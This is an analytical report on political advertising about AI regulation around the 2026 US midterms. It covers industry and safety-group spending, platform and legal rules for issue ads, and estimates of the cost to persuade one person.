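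The networks mostly backed likely winners in the primaries, so their results are weak evidence that the ads worked in spring and stopped working in autumn. A group that backs only candidates with a 90% chance of winning will win about nine times in ten even if its ads have no effect. Sides and colleagues had to correct for the same problem, because campaigns may buy more ads where they already expect to do well.

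The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive November race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The loss may reflect a backlash against AI, but Republicans also lost other close races that night, so a national swing against the party could explain it just as well.

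### Ads that left out AI

Many of the networks' ads could not have changed anyone's opinion of AI because they never mentioned it. Koltai found that Leading the Future funded an ad praising a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also ran ads that sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience. The Texas Tribune (2026) had reported the pattern in Texas by the spring.

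This makes sense if the networks cared more about earning legislators' gratitude than about persuading the public. A candidate who wins with their help knows who paid for the ads, whatever the ads were about. The choice of topics also suggests that the networks' advisers did not expect praise for AI to win votes. As a result, much of the industry's political budget went on messages that did not compete with those of AI-risk groups.

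The industry's network also became more cautious. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that in July the network still had $31.5 million and expected to support many more candidates. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and reported $34 million in hand across the network (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)). Sledge calculated that 5% of the direct spending by AI political committees had gone to contested general-election races. The final share was probably a little higher, since the South Carolina money alone was 6% of the $79 million that Stan reports for the whole cycle.

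Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centers and AI systems they never asked for. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Some of the retreat may have a more ordinary explanation, since legislators in safe seats will still be in office in January and their support costs less to win.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that groups favouring AI safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million by groups favouring lighter rules. That lead is small and depends on donors who could stop giving. The AI industry could also easily outspend the safety side if a bill threatened its profits.

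### Candidates who ran against the technology companies

Candidates were more willing to raise the subject. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about technology companies in 136 races for Congress and governor between July and the end of October. Democratic campaigns ran them in 125 of those races and Republican campaigns in 28, so both parties ran them in at least 17 races. The group cites estimates that campaigns spent $60 million on these ads.

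The count comes from an advocacy group that wants Democrats to use this message, and it defines relevant ads broadly. The group searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", so an ad about children's social media accounts would be included. But it probably missed some ads, because it could not monitor every station or streaming service. It also kept only one copy of each ad, so the number of races doesn't show how often viewers saw the ads.

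The Tech Oversight Project argues that campaigns test their messages before spending large sums, so this message must work if so many Democrats chose it. Their choice is reasonable evidence that the ads did well in the campaigns' own tests, though campaigns also copy each other. It isn't evidence that warnings about losing control of AI win votes, because most of the ads blamed technology companies for high bills or for buying favours in Washington. In Alaska, for example, the Democrat Mary Peltola told voters that Big Tech's data centers were pushing up what they paid.

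### When opponents also support guardrails

Leading the Future says it supports national AI rules, and its main demand is that they override state laws. After Bores lost, the group's co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

An industry ad that presents a weak law as regulation may be harder to answer than one claiming that AI is safe. Most people already want AI regulated, and an AI-risk ad that asks only for regulation gives them no reason to prefer one law to another. The industry could benefit from that ad by offering a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws. A group that expects this could use its ads to tell viewers which state protections the federal law would remove and who would still have the power to stop a dangerous release.

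## What do the law and the advertising platforms allow?

An ad can tell viewers which bill to support and what the bill would do, but more specific ads are subject to more rules. Suppose that in the autumn of 2026 an AI safety group wants to run a 30-second video that ends with the line "Tell your senator to back the AI safety bill". The rules depend mainly on where the ad runs and who pays for it, and in some places on whether it names the senator.

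### Social media and YouTube

Meta accepts such ads on Facebook and Instagram, but the buyer of any ad about a political figure, an election or a social issue needs authorization first, according to its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*. Meta's *Prohibiting social issue, electoral and political ads in the EU* defines social issues as sensitive, heavily debated topics that may influence an election or relate to existing or proposed legislation. AI isn't on Meta's European list of topics, but an ad about a bill would probably need authorization anyway. For example, under *Updates to Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics in the US* (Harbath and Schiff, 2019), an ad that merely encourages people to recycle can run as an ordinary ad, but one that supports or opposes legislation can't.

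To get authorization, the group has to prove who it is and where it is based. Meta then adds a "Paid for by" line to the ad and keeps it in a public library for seven years. Meta also blocks new political and social-issue ads in the last week of an American election campaign because, it says, opponents may not have time to contest new claims (Meta, 2026). Ads that at least one person has already seen can keep running. If an AI system had escaped from a laboratory on October 28, no group could have launched a Facebook ad about it before the midterms on November 3.

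Meta also requires ad buyers to disclose any realistic AI-generated picture, video or sound of an event that never happened, such as an imagined AI disaster. Since June 2026, Meta has used software to detect and label AI-generated material that buyers didn't disclose.

Google, which also sells the ads on YouTube, has no special category for issue ads in the United States, so they can run under its ordinary rules unless they count as election ads. Google's *Political content* defines an election ad as one that features a party, a state ballot measure, or a candidate or current officeholder at federal or state level. An ad that names a senator is therefore an election ad, even if it is entirely about a bill and the senator's next election is four years away. It is unclear whether an ad that says only "your senator" also counts. For an election ad, Google has to verify the group running it and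 show who paid. The group can choose its audience only by location, age, gender and the content people are viewing, and it can't use Ad Grants, Google's free advertising for charities.

TikTok refuses the ad altogether. Its *Politics, Governments, and Elections* policy, last updated in October 2025, bans paid advocacy for or against legislation and policy proposals, including videos that a group pays creators to make. The rules also cover the page an ad links to, so a vague video that leads to a petition for the bill would probably break them too. "Hands" might not pass either, since it ends with a call to "regulate AI".

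X's *Political Content* policy classifies an ad for or against legislation as "political campaigning". The buyer must be certified and must be either a citizen of the country where the ad runs or an organisation based there. A British group such as ControlAI would therefore need an American entity to buy such an ad in the United States. X's *Cause-based advertising policy* says the company believes advertising should not drive legislative outcomes, but its restrictions don't apply to cause ads shown only in the United States.

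Reddit has the most unusual conditions. Its *Political Advertisements* policy classes an ad as political if it asks people to call Congress or sign a petition, or if it deals with a topic of possible legislative importance. The second test could cover the long posts by AIGSI and AISGF about AI killing everyone, even if the posts never mention a bill. Before a group can advertise, its representative has to answer users' questions in a live session, and every ad must link to that session. Reddit also bans attack ads and accepts only ads about federal issues, so a campaign for a state AI law couldn't run there. Search Engine Journal reported in 2020 that Reddit had begun to class issue ads as political.

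| Platform | Would it run the ad in the United States? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Identity check, "Paid for by" line, no new ads in the last week of a campaign |
| Google and YouTube | Yes | Few if the ad is not an election ad; otherwise verification and limited targeting |
| TikTok | No | The ban includes paid creators |
| X | Yes | Certification, American buyer, entry in a public report |
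| Reddit | Yes | Certification, live question session, federal issues only, no targeting by postcode or gender |

Targeting limits can make an ad much more expensive. Suppose a group has a list of 50,000 people in one state who are likely to call their senator. X allows buyers to upload such lists, so at an assumed price of $20 per thousand impressions, showing the ad once to everyone on the list would cost $1,000. If the group names the senator in a YouTube ad and can only narrow the audience to adults over 45, it may have to show the ad to a million people to reach the same 50,000, which would cost $20,000. Some of the other 950,000 might also call, but probably at a much lower rate. Leaving out the senator's name could save most of that money, but the ad would put less pressure on the senator.

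### Ads that platforms refused

There are no well-known cases of a platform refusing an AI-risk ad, but Meta removed an ad by another campaign group, Ekō, in February 2025. The ad urged Congress to oversee Elon Musk's access to government data. Meta cited a rule on "Unacceptable Business Practices", according to Joe.My.God.'s *Meta Axes Facebook Ad Critical Of Musk And DOGE* (2025), but it was unclear how the ad had broken that rule.

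In September 2026 the studio behind a documentary about Musk had similar trouble buying ads for the film, according to Raw Story's *Musk documentary hits ‘political’ problem at major social media platforms* (2026). Byrne (2026), in *Revealed*, reported that YouTube, TikTok and Meta refused the ads and that X had not returned the distributor's calls. Musk holds no elected office, so Google's definition of an election ad would not obviously cover the film. The published rules are therefore only a rough guide to what a platform will accept.

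The International Documentary Association considers Meta one of the strictest platforms, especially compared with Google and YouTube. Filmmakers and climate groups have complained for years that Meta applies its social-issue rules to ordinary promotion. Media Matters reports that Dave Kendall couldn't pay to promote a post about a climate documentary, and argues that Meta let some companies linked to fossil fuels avoid the same rules. Femia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that advocates of abortion pills couldn't tell which educational ads Meta would permit.

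The climate groups' complaint could easily apply to AI. An ad warning about a chatbot may count as a social-issue ad and need authorization, while an ad selling the same chatbot is treated as a commercial. Meta also has a stake in the argument. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* describes a campaign by the American Edge Project, which Meta helped to fund. This gives AI-risk groups a reason to keep records of every refusal, though it doesn't show that Meta treats opposing ads unfairly.

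### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, none of the five platforms would run a version of the ad addressed to European legislators. *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which took full effect on October 10, 2025, still allows political advertising. According to the European Commission, sellers have to label each ad and show who paid for it, what it cost and whether the buyer targeted particular people. Online, sellers also need people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them.

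The definition of a political ad covers any ad that is likely and intended to influence a legislative or regulatory process, even if no politician or party is involved. News and other editorial content is exempt, and so are opinions expressed in a personal capacity, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The rules therefore don't cover a creator who warns about AI on their own initiative, but a group that pays the creator to call for a new law is probably buying a political ad.

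Meta stopped carrying political and social-issue ads in the EU on October 6, 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company called the EU's requirements unworkable, objected most to the limits on targeting, and said regulators might not accept even a redesigned product. Meta makes most of its money from personalised ads, so it had an interest in portraying the law as impossible to follow. But Google made the same choice, and the ban in its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) uses the regulation's definition, including the part about legislation. TikTok already refused political ads, Reddit excludes ads meant to influence legislation, and X's list of places that allow political ads includes no EU country.

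Meta's examples suggest that its rules leave AI-risk groups little they can advertise. Meta would reject an ad with the question "How can we better tackle climate change?" but accept one for a new electric car. By the same standard, an AI company could advertise its latest model, but a group would risk rejection if its ad raised the question of how to keep that model under control. Advertisers who keep submitting prohibited ads may permanently lose the right to advertise.

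Britain, which is no longer in the EU, has almost the opposite arrangement. The Communications Act 2003 bans political advertising on television and radio, including ads that try to change the law or influence government policy. The Act also bars advertisers whose aims are mainly political from running any ads there, so ControlAI probably couldn't buy a television ad even to recruit volunteers. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2013, by nine votes to eight, in a case about an animal rights group's attempt to advertise about the treatment of primates.

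The ban doesn't apply to cinemas, posters, newspapers or the internet. On Google, a British ad about a bill needs no special verification unless it features a party, a member of Parliament or a candidate. These rules make online video much more important to a British campaign than to an American one.

### Issue ads and election ads in the United States

American law has no similar ban on issue ads. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court limited some campaign finance rules to messages that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat, with words such as "vote for" or "defeat". An ad reading "Tell your senator to back the AI safety bill" contains no such words, so it is an issue ad, and a group can spend as much as it likes on it.

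Congress added a stricter rule in 2002 for ads that run close to an election. It covers broadcast, cable and satellite ads that refer to a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election and can reach at least 50,000 of the candidate's voters. Once a buyer spends more than $10,000 on such ads in a year, it has to report them to the Federal Election Commission. In 2026 the 60-day period began on September 4. An ad that leaves out the candidate's name may still be covered, because "your Congressman" counts as a clear reference under the commission's rules. "Your senator" is less clear, since every state has two. The rule doesn't apply to internet ads, so the group could run the same video on YouTube without filing this report.

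### Charities and lobbying

If a charity buys the ad, tax law restricts it more than election law does. Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts, and in return the charity must not make lobbying a substantial part of its work. Charities can choose a fixed formula instead of this vague test. They may then spend up to 20% of their first $500,000 of annual spending on lobbying, plus 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. No more than a quarter of that allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about specific legislation.

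| Charity's annual spending | Limit on all lobbying | Limit on grassroots lobbying | Impressions at $20 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 1.25 million |
| $4 million | $350,000 | $87,500 | 4.4 million |
| $17 million or more | $1 million | $250,000 | 12.5 million |

Even the largest charity could therefore buy only about one and a half ad showings per adult in North Carolina. A charity that spends more than its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and may lose its tax exemption if it repeatedly overspends.

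The lobbying limit applies only if an ad refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages viewers to act, so an ad that mentions no bill is usually exempt. A charity could spend its whole budget on ads like "Hands", which calls for regulation in general. Skocpol criticised the climate ads for giving too little detail about the bill, and the tax rules give charities a financial reason to make their AI ads just as vague.

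The rules become stricter just before a vote. In the two weeks before a legislature or committee votes on a highly publicised bill, tax officials presume that a charity's mass-media ad is grassroots lobbying if it takes a view on the bill's subject and either mentions the bill or encourages people to contact legislators. Because an ad's effect fades quickly, these two weeks are often the best time to run one.

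A 501(c)(4) group such as Public First Action avoids these limits. It can spend all its money on lobbying for its cause and generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity, giving $1 million to a 501(c)(4) costs as much as giving about $1.54 million to a charity. Many organisations run both, using the charity for research and general education and the 501(c)(4) for ads about bills. Anthropic's condition on its gifts to Public First Action concerns candidates, so it would not prevent the group from spending the money on this ad.

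### What television stations can refuse

American stations have to sell reasonable amounts of time to candidates for federal office and can't censor their ads, but issue groups have no such right. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that broadcasters could decline editorial advertising, ruling against a group of business executives who wanted to buy time for messages opposing the Vietnam War. A station can also be liable for a defamatory issue ad, so it may demand evidence before airing claims that a named AI company broke its safety promises.

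Issue groups also pay more than candidates for airtime. In the 60 days before a general election, stations must offer candidates their lowest rate for the same kind of airtime, but they can charge advocacy groups as much as buyers will pay. The Federal Communications Commission issued new guidance on these discounts in March 2026. It might have helped Republicans buy more discounted airtime, but the effort had run into trouble by August, according to Techdirt's *political advertising*. An AI safety group buying ads in October would have competed with candidates for the same commercial breaks without being entitled to their discounts.

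Stations have to publish details of issue ads about national legislation in an online public file, including who asked to buy the time, the subject, the price, when the ad ran and the names of the buyer's leaders. They also have to record requests they turn down, so these files are a good place to look for rejected AI-risk ads. Stations only have to keep the records for two years, compared with seven in Meta's library.

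### Where the money can go instead

A group that can't or won't meet a platform's conditions can buy other kinds of advertising. In the United States, a sponsored segment in a YouTube creator's video is a private deal, so it generally doesn't appear in a public ad library. Cinemas and billboard owners can set their own terms and don't have to publish their sales in a federal file. MIRI avoids nearly all the platform rules by advertising in cinemas and at outdoor sites in New York, although it has not given this as a reason for choosing them. Companies and advocacy groups also sponsor newsletters that congressional staff read. Transformer reported that the American Edge Project sponsored Axios and Politico newsletters.

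Streaming services can show ads to television viewers without the public file that broadcasters must keep. But they can also refuse issue ads and change their rules at short notice. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon forces news ads off kids' and family titles* that Amazon barred news advertisers from political advocacy on its streaming television. That rule applies to news outlets, but Amazon would be free to write a similar one for AI safety groups.

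These alternatives can be less efficient than their prices suggest. Advertisers can't limit a cinema ad to people who are likely to call a senator, and with a billboard they can choose little more than the neighbourhood. Small groups also have to find a new seller for each kind of purchase, while one authorized Meta account can reach people in every state.

The public also loses information. Researchers can find Facebook ads and broadcast purchases in official records, but they have to rely on sponsors and reporters to learn about most deals with creators, cinemas and billboard owners. If AI-risk groups move their money to those channels, public records will show less advertising even if total spending is rising. Their opponents could hide purchases the same way.

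## What does it cost to persuade one person?

Facebook ads, cinema spots and sponsored videos reach different people at different prices, so a group choosing between them needs a common measure. The most useful one is cost per persuaded person, which is spending divided by the number of people whose opinion the spending changed. For bought ads,

cost per persuaded person = (CPM / 1,000) × exposures per person / persuasive effect

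CPM is the price of 1,000 impressions, and the effect is a proportion, so one percentage point is 0.01.

At a CPM (price per thousand showings) of $25, one showing costs 2.5 cents and eight cost 20 cents. If eight showings raise support for a law by one percentage point, the group has to reach 100 people to gain one supporter, which costs $20. If the effect has a half-life of one week, a sixteenth of it remains after four weeks, and the cost per person still persuaded is $320.

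The formula gives a net figure, so a one-point gain could mean that one person in 100 started supporting the law, or that four did and three others turned against it.

Showing the ad less often can lower the cost per person persuaded. If four showings raised support by 0.7 percentage points, each new supporter would cost about $14, but the group would gain 30% fewer of them from the same audience.

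### Production, attention and zero effects

The $20 per person covers only airtime. In *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, Tappin and Hewitt (2024) subtract the cost of making a message from the budget before calculating how many people it will influence. If a group with $100,000 spends $20,000 on making its ad, the remaining $80,000 buys enough airtime to persuade 4,000 people instead of 5,000, which raises the total cost to $25 per person. With a budget of $1 million, making the same ad would add only about 40 cents per person.

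Inattention matters more. If the one-point effect was measured in a survey experiment where everyone watched the ad, but half the real audience ignores it, the cost per person persuaded doubles.

| Assumption | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|
| Airtime only, one-point effect | $20 |
| A fifth of the budget goes on production | $25 |
| Half the audience ignores the ad | $40 |
| Four weeks pass, with a one-week half-life | $320 |
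| All three | $800 |

Production costs also affect whether testing several ads is worthwhile. Tappin and Hewitt assume $1,000 per message and 75 cents per survey respondent, so a small test of two messages costs $2,675, and a campaign with $105,000 needs only a slightly better message to earn that back. Television ads cost far more to make, and if each one costs $100,000, making and testing five might cost $550,000. If the best ad is 50% more effective than the average one, a campaign with $8 million would persuade about 40% more people than if it had made one ad and spent the rest on airtime, but a campaign with $1.2 million would persuade fewer. A smaller group could test rough versions and film only the winner. But Tappin and Hewitt warn that there is little evidence on how well a message's result in a survey predicts its result in a real campaign.

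If an ad has no effect, the cost per person persuaded is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Aggarwal and colleagues found no overall effect on turnout from Acronym's $8.9 million of ads in 2020, so nobody can calculate a cost per extra voter. Small effects cause a similar problem. If an experiment finds an effect of one percentage point, with a margin of error of one point either way, the cost in the $20 example could be anything from $10 to infinity. The number of people persuaded per $1,000 is a clearer measure. In this example, it is about 50 but could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

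### A measured cost from vaccine ads

The best-supported figure comes from public health. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) pooled 819 randomized experiments on Facebook and Instagram ads about COVID-19 vaccines. These were nearly all such experiments on the two platforms, so the result is not skewed by advertisers publishing only their successes.

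The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people, which is just under 2 cents per person. On average, they raised the share of favourable survey answers by 0.55 percentage points. Dividing the cost per person reached by this increase gives about $3.41 per person influenced.

An AI-risk group in the United States can expect to pay more. The vaccine campaigns ran in nearly every country, including many where ads are probably much cheaper. They were also best at teaching people practical information. Knowledge of how to get vaccinated rose by 1.23 points, but Athey and colleagues found no significant average effect on willingness to get vaccinated.

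They also estimated a cost of $5.68 per extra vaccination, but they had no records of who got vaccinated, so they assumed that a change in survey answers would lead to vaccinations at the rate suggested by differences between US counties. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* reports three large studies, two of them randomized, that measured vaccination rates directly. The studies tested UNICEF ads in Ukraine, India and Pakistan and found that the ads had no effect on vaccination rates.

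Counting people who remember an ad makes persuasion look much cheaper than it is. In *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico*, the most memorable of five campaigns raised ad recall by 11.6 points. The campaigns that increased belief in the importance of vaccination did so by only 1.4 to 3.2 points.

### Where the $100 estimate comes from

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs about $100 with conventional campaigning and $48 to $74 with chatbots. The estimates combine survey experiments with advertising prices and experts' guesses.

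In their first experiment, some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that immigrants in the country illegally should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. That decline implies a half-life of about 25 days, close to the 30 days that Hill and colleagues estimated from the Iraq data.

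Participants had to watch the video, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in a real campaign of unskippable YouTube ads. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1%, which reduced the five-week effect to 0.05 percentage points. Campaign professionals told them that 1,000 impressions cost about $50 during the 2024 election, or 5 cents each, so persuading one person would cost about $100 ($0.05 ÷ 0.0005).

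The table shows the cost with other assumptions. The lower prices are the two ends of a range based on Google's data.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | CPM of $50 | CPM of $8.10 | CPM of $2.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer) | $100 | $16 | $5.40 |
| 14% (median answer) | $7 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| 60% (highest answer) | $1.67 | $0.27 | $0.09 |

The $100 estimate uses the most pessimistic answer and the highest price, but it is not an upper limit because the real effect could be zero. The 5-point effect also came from a three-minute video that the researchers chose because it had worked well before. The price was for YouTube ads, which are usually much shorter. Their second experiment used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds but measured opinion only immediately afterwards.

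Chen and colleagues assumed the full 5-point effect, which is more favorable to the chatbots. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat, which led to 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. Under that assumption, persuading one person cost $74. Offering people $1 to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys, reduced it to $48.

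There is some reason to treat the two methods differently, since people have to pay attention to type replies to a chatbot but may ignore a YouTube ad. But the conclusion that chatbots are cheaper depends on treating them differently. At a CPM of $50, ads cost less than the cheapest chatbot method if just over 2% of their survey effect remains. If 14% remains, which is the experts' median estimate, ads cost about a seventh as much. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect.

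Chatbots are also hard to use on a large scale. The researchers offered $1, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000. The models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. Newer ones may be more persuasive or attract more people.

AIGSI and AISGF call their work the most effective way to spend money right now. Their Reddit ads cost 10 to 50 cents per click, so if one visitor in ten talked to the groups' chatbot, each conversation would cost $1 to $5. If those conversations had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, persuading one person would cost $20 to $100. That would be competitive with ads, but the groups have published no controlled test showing an effect of that size.

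### What $8 million could do in five states

If it costs $100 to persuade one person, the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) "Protect What's Human" campaign would persuade 80,000 people with $8 million, the upper limit Hardin gave. The campaign's five launch states have 24.2 million adults, according to the US Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026), so that is about one adult in 300.

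The full $8 million comes to 33 cents per adult. Dividing that by the cost per persuaded person gives the share of adults the campaign would persuade.

| Cost per persuaded person | People persuaded | Share of adults in the five states |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | 1.1 million | 4.7% |
| $20 | 400,000 | 1.7% |
| $100 | 80,000 | 0.3% |
| $320 | 25,000 | 0.1% |

An ordinary state poll of 1,000 people would miss all of these except perhaps the first. At $100 per person, persuading 5% of adults in the five states would cost about $121 million.

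### Counting minutes of attention

Persuasion is expensive to measure, so some funders of AI safety videos count attention instead. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer minute (QAVM) for comparing YouTube channels:

QAVM per dollar = viewer minutes × Qa × Qf × Qm / cost

Qa rates the audience. A person chosen at random from the world scores 1, and someone with more influence or money scores higher. Qf rates how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and rates how closely the message matches the evaluator's own values. For example, if people watch a video that cost $1,000 for a total of 100,000 minutes, and its Qa is 4, its Qf is 0.5 and its Qm is 0.75, it yields 150 QAVM per dollar.

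Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM) per dollar. By comparison, paying to promote a video on YouTube buys about 8 unadjusted viewer minutes per dollar, at 3 cents for a 15-second view. A 30-second Super Bowl ad that costs $8 million and reaches 120 million people also buys about 8 minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average hourly income to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

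The Super Bowl figure of 8 and the channels' figure of 300 are not directly comparable because only the channels' figure includes quality weights. Abramovitch and Chen suggest tripling the Super Bowl figure to 24 because its viewers are mostly American. Abramovitch also defended using income as a rough guide to audience quality, which would give the average American a weight of about 7 and raise the figure from 8 to more than 50. A low Qf could reduce it again. These comparisons also leave out the cost of making the ads.

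Mox announced a fellowship for 20 creators of AI safety content and argued for it using an unadjusted average of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. At that rate, ten minutes of viewing costs about 8 cents. If 0.4% of people who watched a video for that long changed their minds, the cost per person persuaded would match the ad campaign's $20. Creators could plausibly persuade that share of newcomers, but many people who choose to watch a video about AI safety already agree with it.

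### Objections to viewer minutes

Critics object that the weights are subjective. Miles's audience got a weight of 12, partly because nearly all of the roughly 50 people Abramovitch asked named Miles first. Abramovitch asked most of them at gatherings in San Francisco, and accepted that this favoured channels popular with people interested in AI safety. One creator, whose YouTube channel had a combined weight of 0.2, used the same method and got 2.7. Abramovitch and Chen expected people to disagree about quality, and published a spreadsheet in which anyone can inspect the weights and enter their own. A funder still has to decide whose weights to use.

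The first version also contained large data errors. Trazzi (2025) notes in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that the viewing time for Trazzi's TikTok clips was wrong by a factor of ten. Correcting it raised the clips' result from 18 to 160 viewer minutes per dollar. The analysis also compared the views of FLI's whole YouTube channel with an estimated budget for its podcast. Miles calculated that errors in cost and viewing time had made his work look about 13 times less cost-effective than it was.

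Abramovitch and Chen welcomed corrections and said they had published early to get them. Abramovitch defended one disputed choice, counting creators' unpaid time as a cost. He argued that a channel would otherwise look cheap until its creator started drawing a salary. His point is fair and applies equally to campaigns that rely on volunteers.

A more basic objection is that people can watch a video without being persuaded by it. One critic compared measuring viewer minutes to counting the bed nets a charity distributes when the aim is to prevent malaria. The hundredth minute probably also matters less to a viewer than the first, so the measure may favour long podcasts over short introductions. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute video and that the value of extra minutes falls only slowly, but neither side had experimental evidence.

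Trazzi would count actions instead. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video solely to get viewers to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A video by the larger channel Rational Animations, made with ControlAI, got 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails, according to people at both groups. Ranking the two videos by viewing time alone would hide this difference. But Trazzi acknowledges that an email count omits viewers who change their minds and act years later.

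A student has proposed spending $14,800 to test the measure against real viewers, in a post on Manifund, a site where people seek funding for projects. Eighty people would watch videos in Berkeley, and the organiser would observe what they understood and whether they wanted to learn more. The results could make Qf more accurate, but without a comparison group the test would not measure persuasion.

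### What is a persuaded person worth?

If 86% of adults already favour independent safety standards, about six in seven showings of an ad for those standards go to people who already agree. To raise support by one point across the whole audience, the ad has to win over 7% of the other 14%. If it wins over only 2% of them, support rises by 0.28 points, and each new supporter costs $71 instead of the $20 they would cost with a one-point rise.

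The same ad might be more cost-effective at raising AI's priority. About 79% of adults leave AI out of their top five issues. If spending $0.20 per adult on ads leads 2% of that group to include it, the cost is about $13 for each person who does. A group should report this cost separately from the cost of winning a new supporter, because a legislator may respond very differently to 1,000 new supporters than to 1,000 existing supporters who now care more.

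The cost also depends on how long people stay persuaded. With a half-life of one week, the average person stays persuaded for about ten days, so spending $20 to persuade someone works out to about $2 per day of support. Keeping 80,000 people persuaded for a year would cost about $58 million. Advertising only in the weeks before a vote would be much cheaper, if the group knows when the vote will be.

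If a campaign targets legislators, the group can calculate the cost of gaining a vote. If it spends $0.20 per person on ads and one in 1,000 of those people calls their state legislator, each call costs $200. In the Michigan experiment, about 22 calls made a legislator roughly 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. At that rate, gaining one vote requires about 22 calls to each of about eight legislators, which costs about $37,000. The same money would persuade about 1,800 members of the public at $20 each. The vote is worth far more if a bill is one vote short in committee, but the supporters are worth more if there is no bill yet, provided they stay persuaded until there is one.

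### A test that would produce a real figure

AI-risk groups could replace these guesses by choosing at random where their ads run and surveying people in places with and without them. The surveys would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect on a question that splits people evenly, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,200 people

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. A question on which 86% already agree needs fewer people, about 19,000 in each group, because answers vary less. The average vaccine experiment that Athey and colleagues analysed had only 1,861 responses in total, and could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 6 points.

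At 75 cents per response, one survey round of 78,400 responses would cost about $59,000. Surveying people in particular places and finding them again later costs more. At an assumed $5 per response, the same round would cost $392,000, or about 5% of an $8 million campaign.

Surveying more people can't make up for testing ads in too few places, because local news and events shift opinion even where no ads run. If these shifts typically differ by 2 points between media markets, a test with 50 markets in each group could not reliably detect an effect smaller than 1.1 points, however many people it surveyed. A campaign limited to five states might have 30 markets in total, and the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 2 points. Pairing similar markets and running the ads in one of each pair, chosen at random, would help detect smaller effects, as would surveying the same people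 before and after the ads.

A sponsor can randomize online ads across much smaller areas. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* describes a trial in which 820 US counties received a high or low intensity of Facebook ads asking people to stay home during the pandemic. The ads ran in 75% of zip codes in high-intensity counties and 25% in low-intensity counties, covering nearly 7,000 zip codes in all. People in the high-intensity counties reduced their travel before the holidays by about one percentage point more, but were no less likely to leave home on the holiday itself.

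Facebook and Instagram also let advertisers randomize individual users, which avoids the problem of local news. Meta limits the number of survey responses per test, but it began granting more exceptions after seeing an early draft of the paper by Athey and colleagues.

The surveys should ask about a specific law and about people's priorities, without mentioning the ads. They should run before the campaign, in the week it ends, and four and twelve weeks later. The sponsor should decide on its questions and analysis in advance and promise to publish the result, even if the measured effect is zero.

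Suppose a sponsor spends $4 million, including production, in markets with 12 million adults, and support there ends up one point higher than in the comparison markets. The campaign has then persuaded 120,000 people at about $33 each. This figure already accounts for inattention, because the surveys include people who never noticed the ads. If the effect falls to 0.3 of a point by the twelfth week, the cost per person still persuaded is about $111.

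Even a test this large would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so the initial cost could be anywhere from $20 to $111. If four sponsors ran similar tests with the same questions and found the same average effect, pooling their results would narrow the range to roughly $25 to $51.
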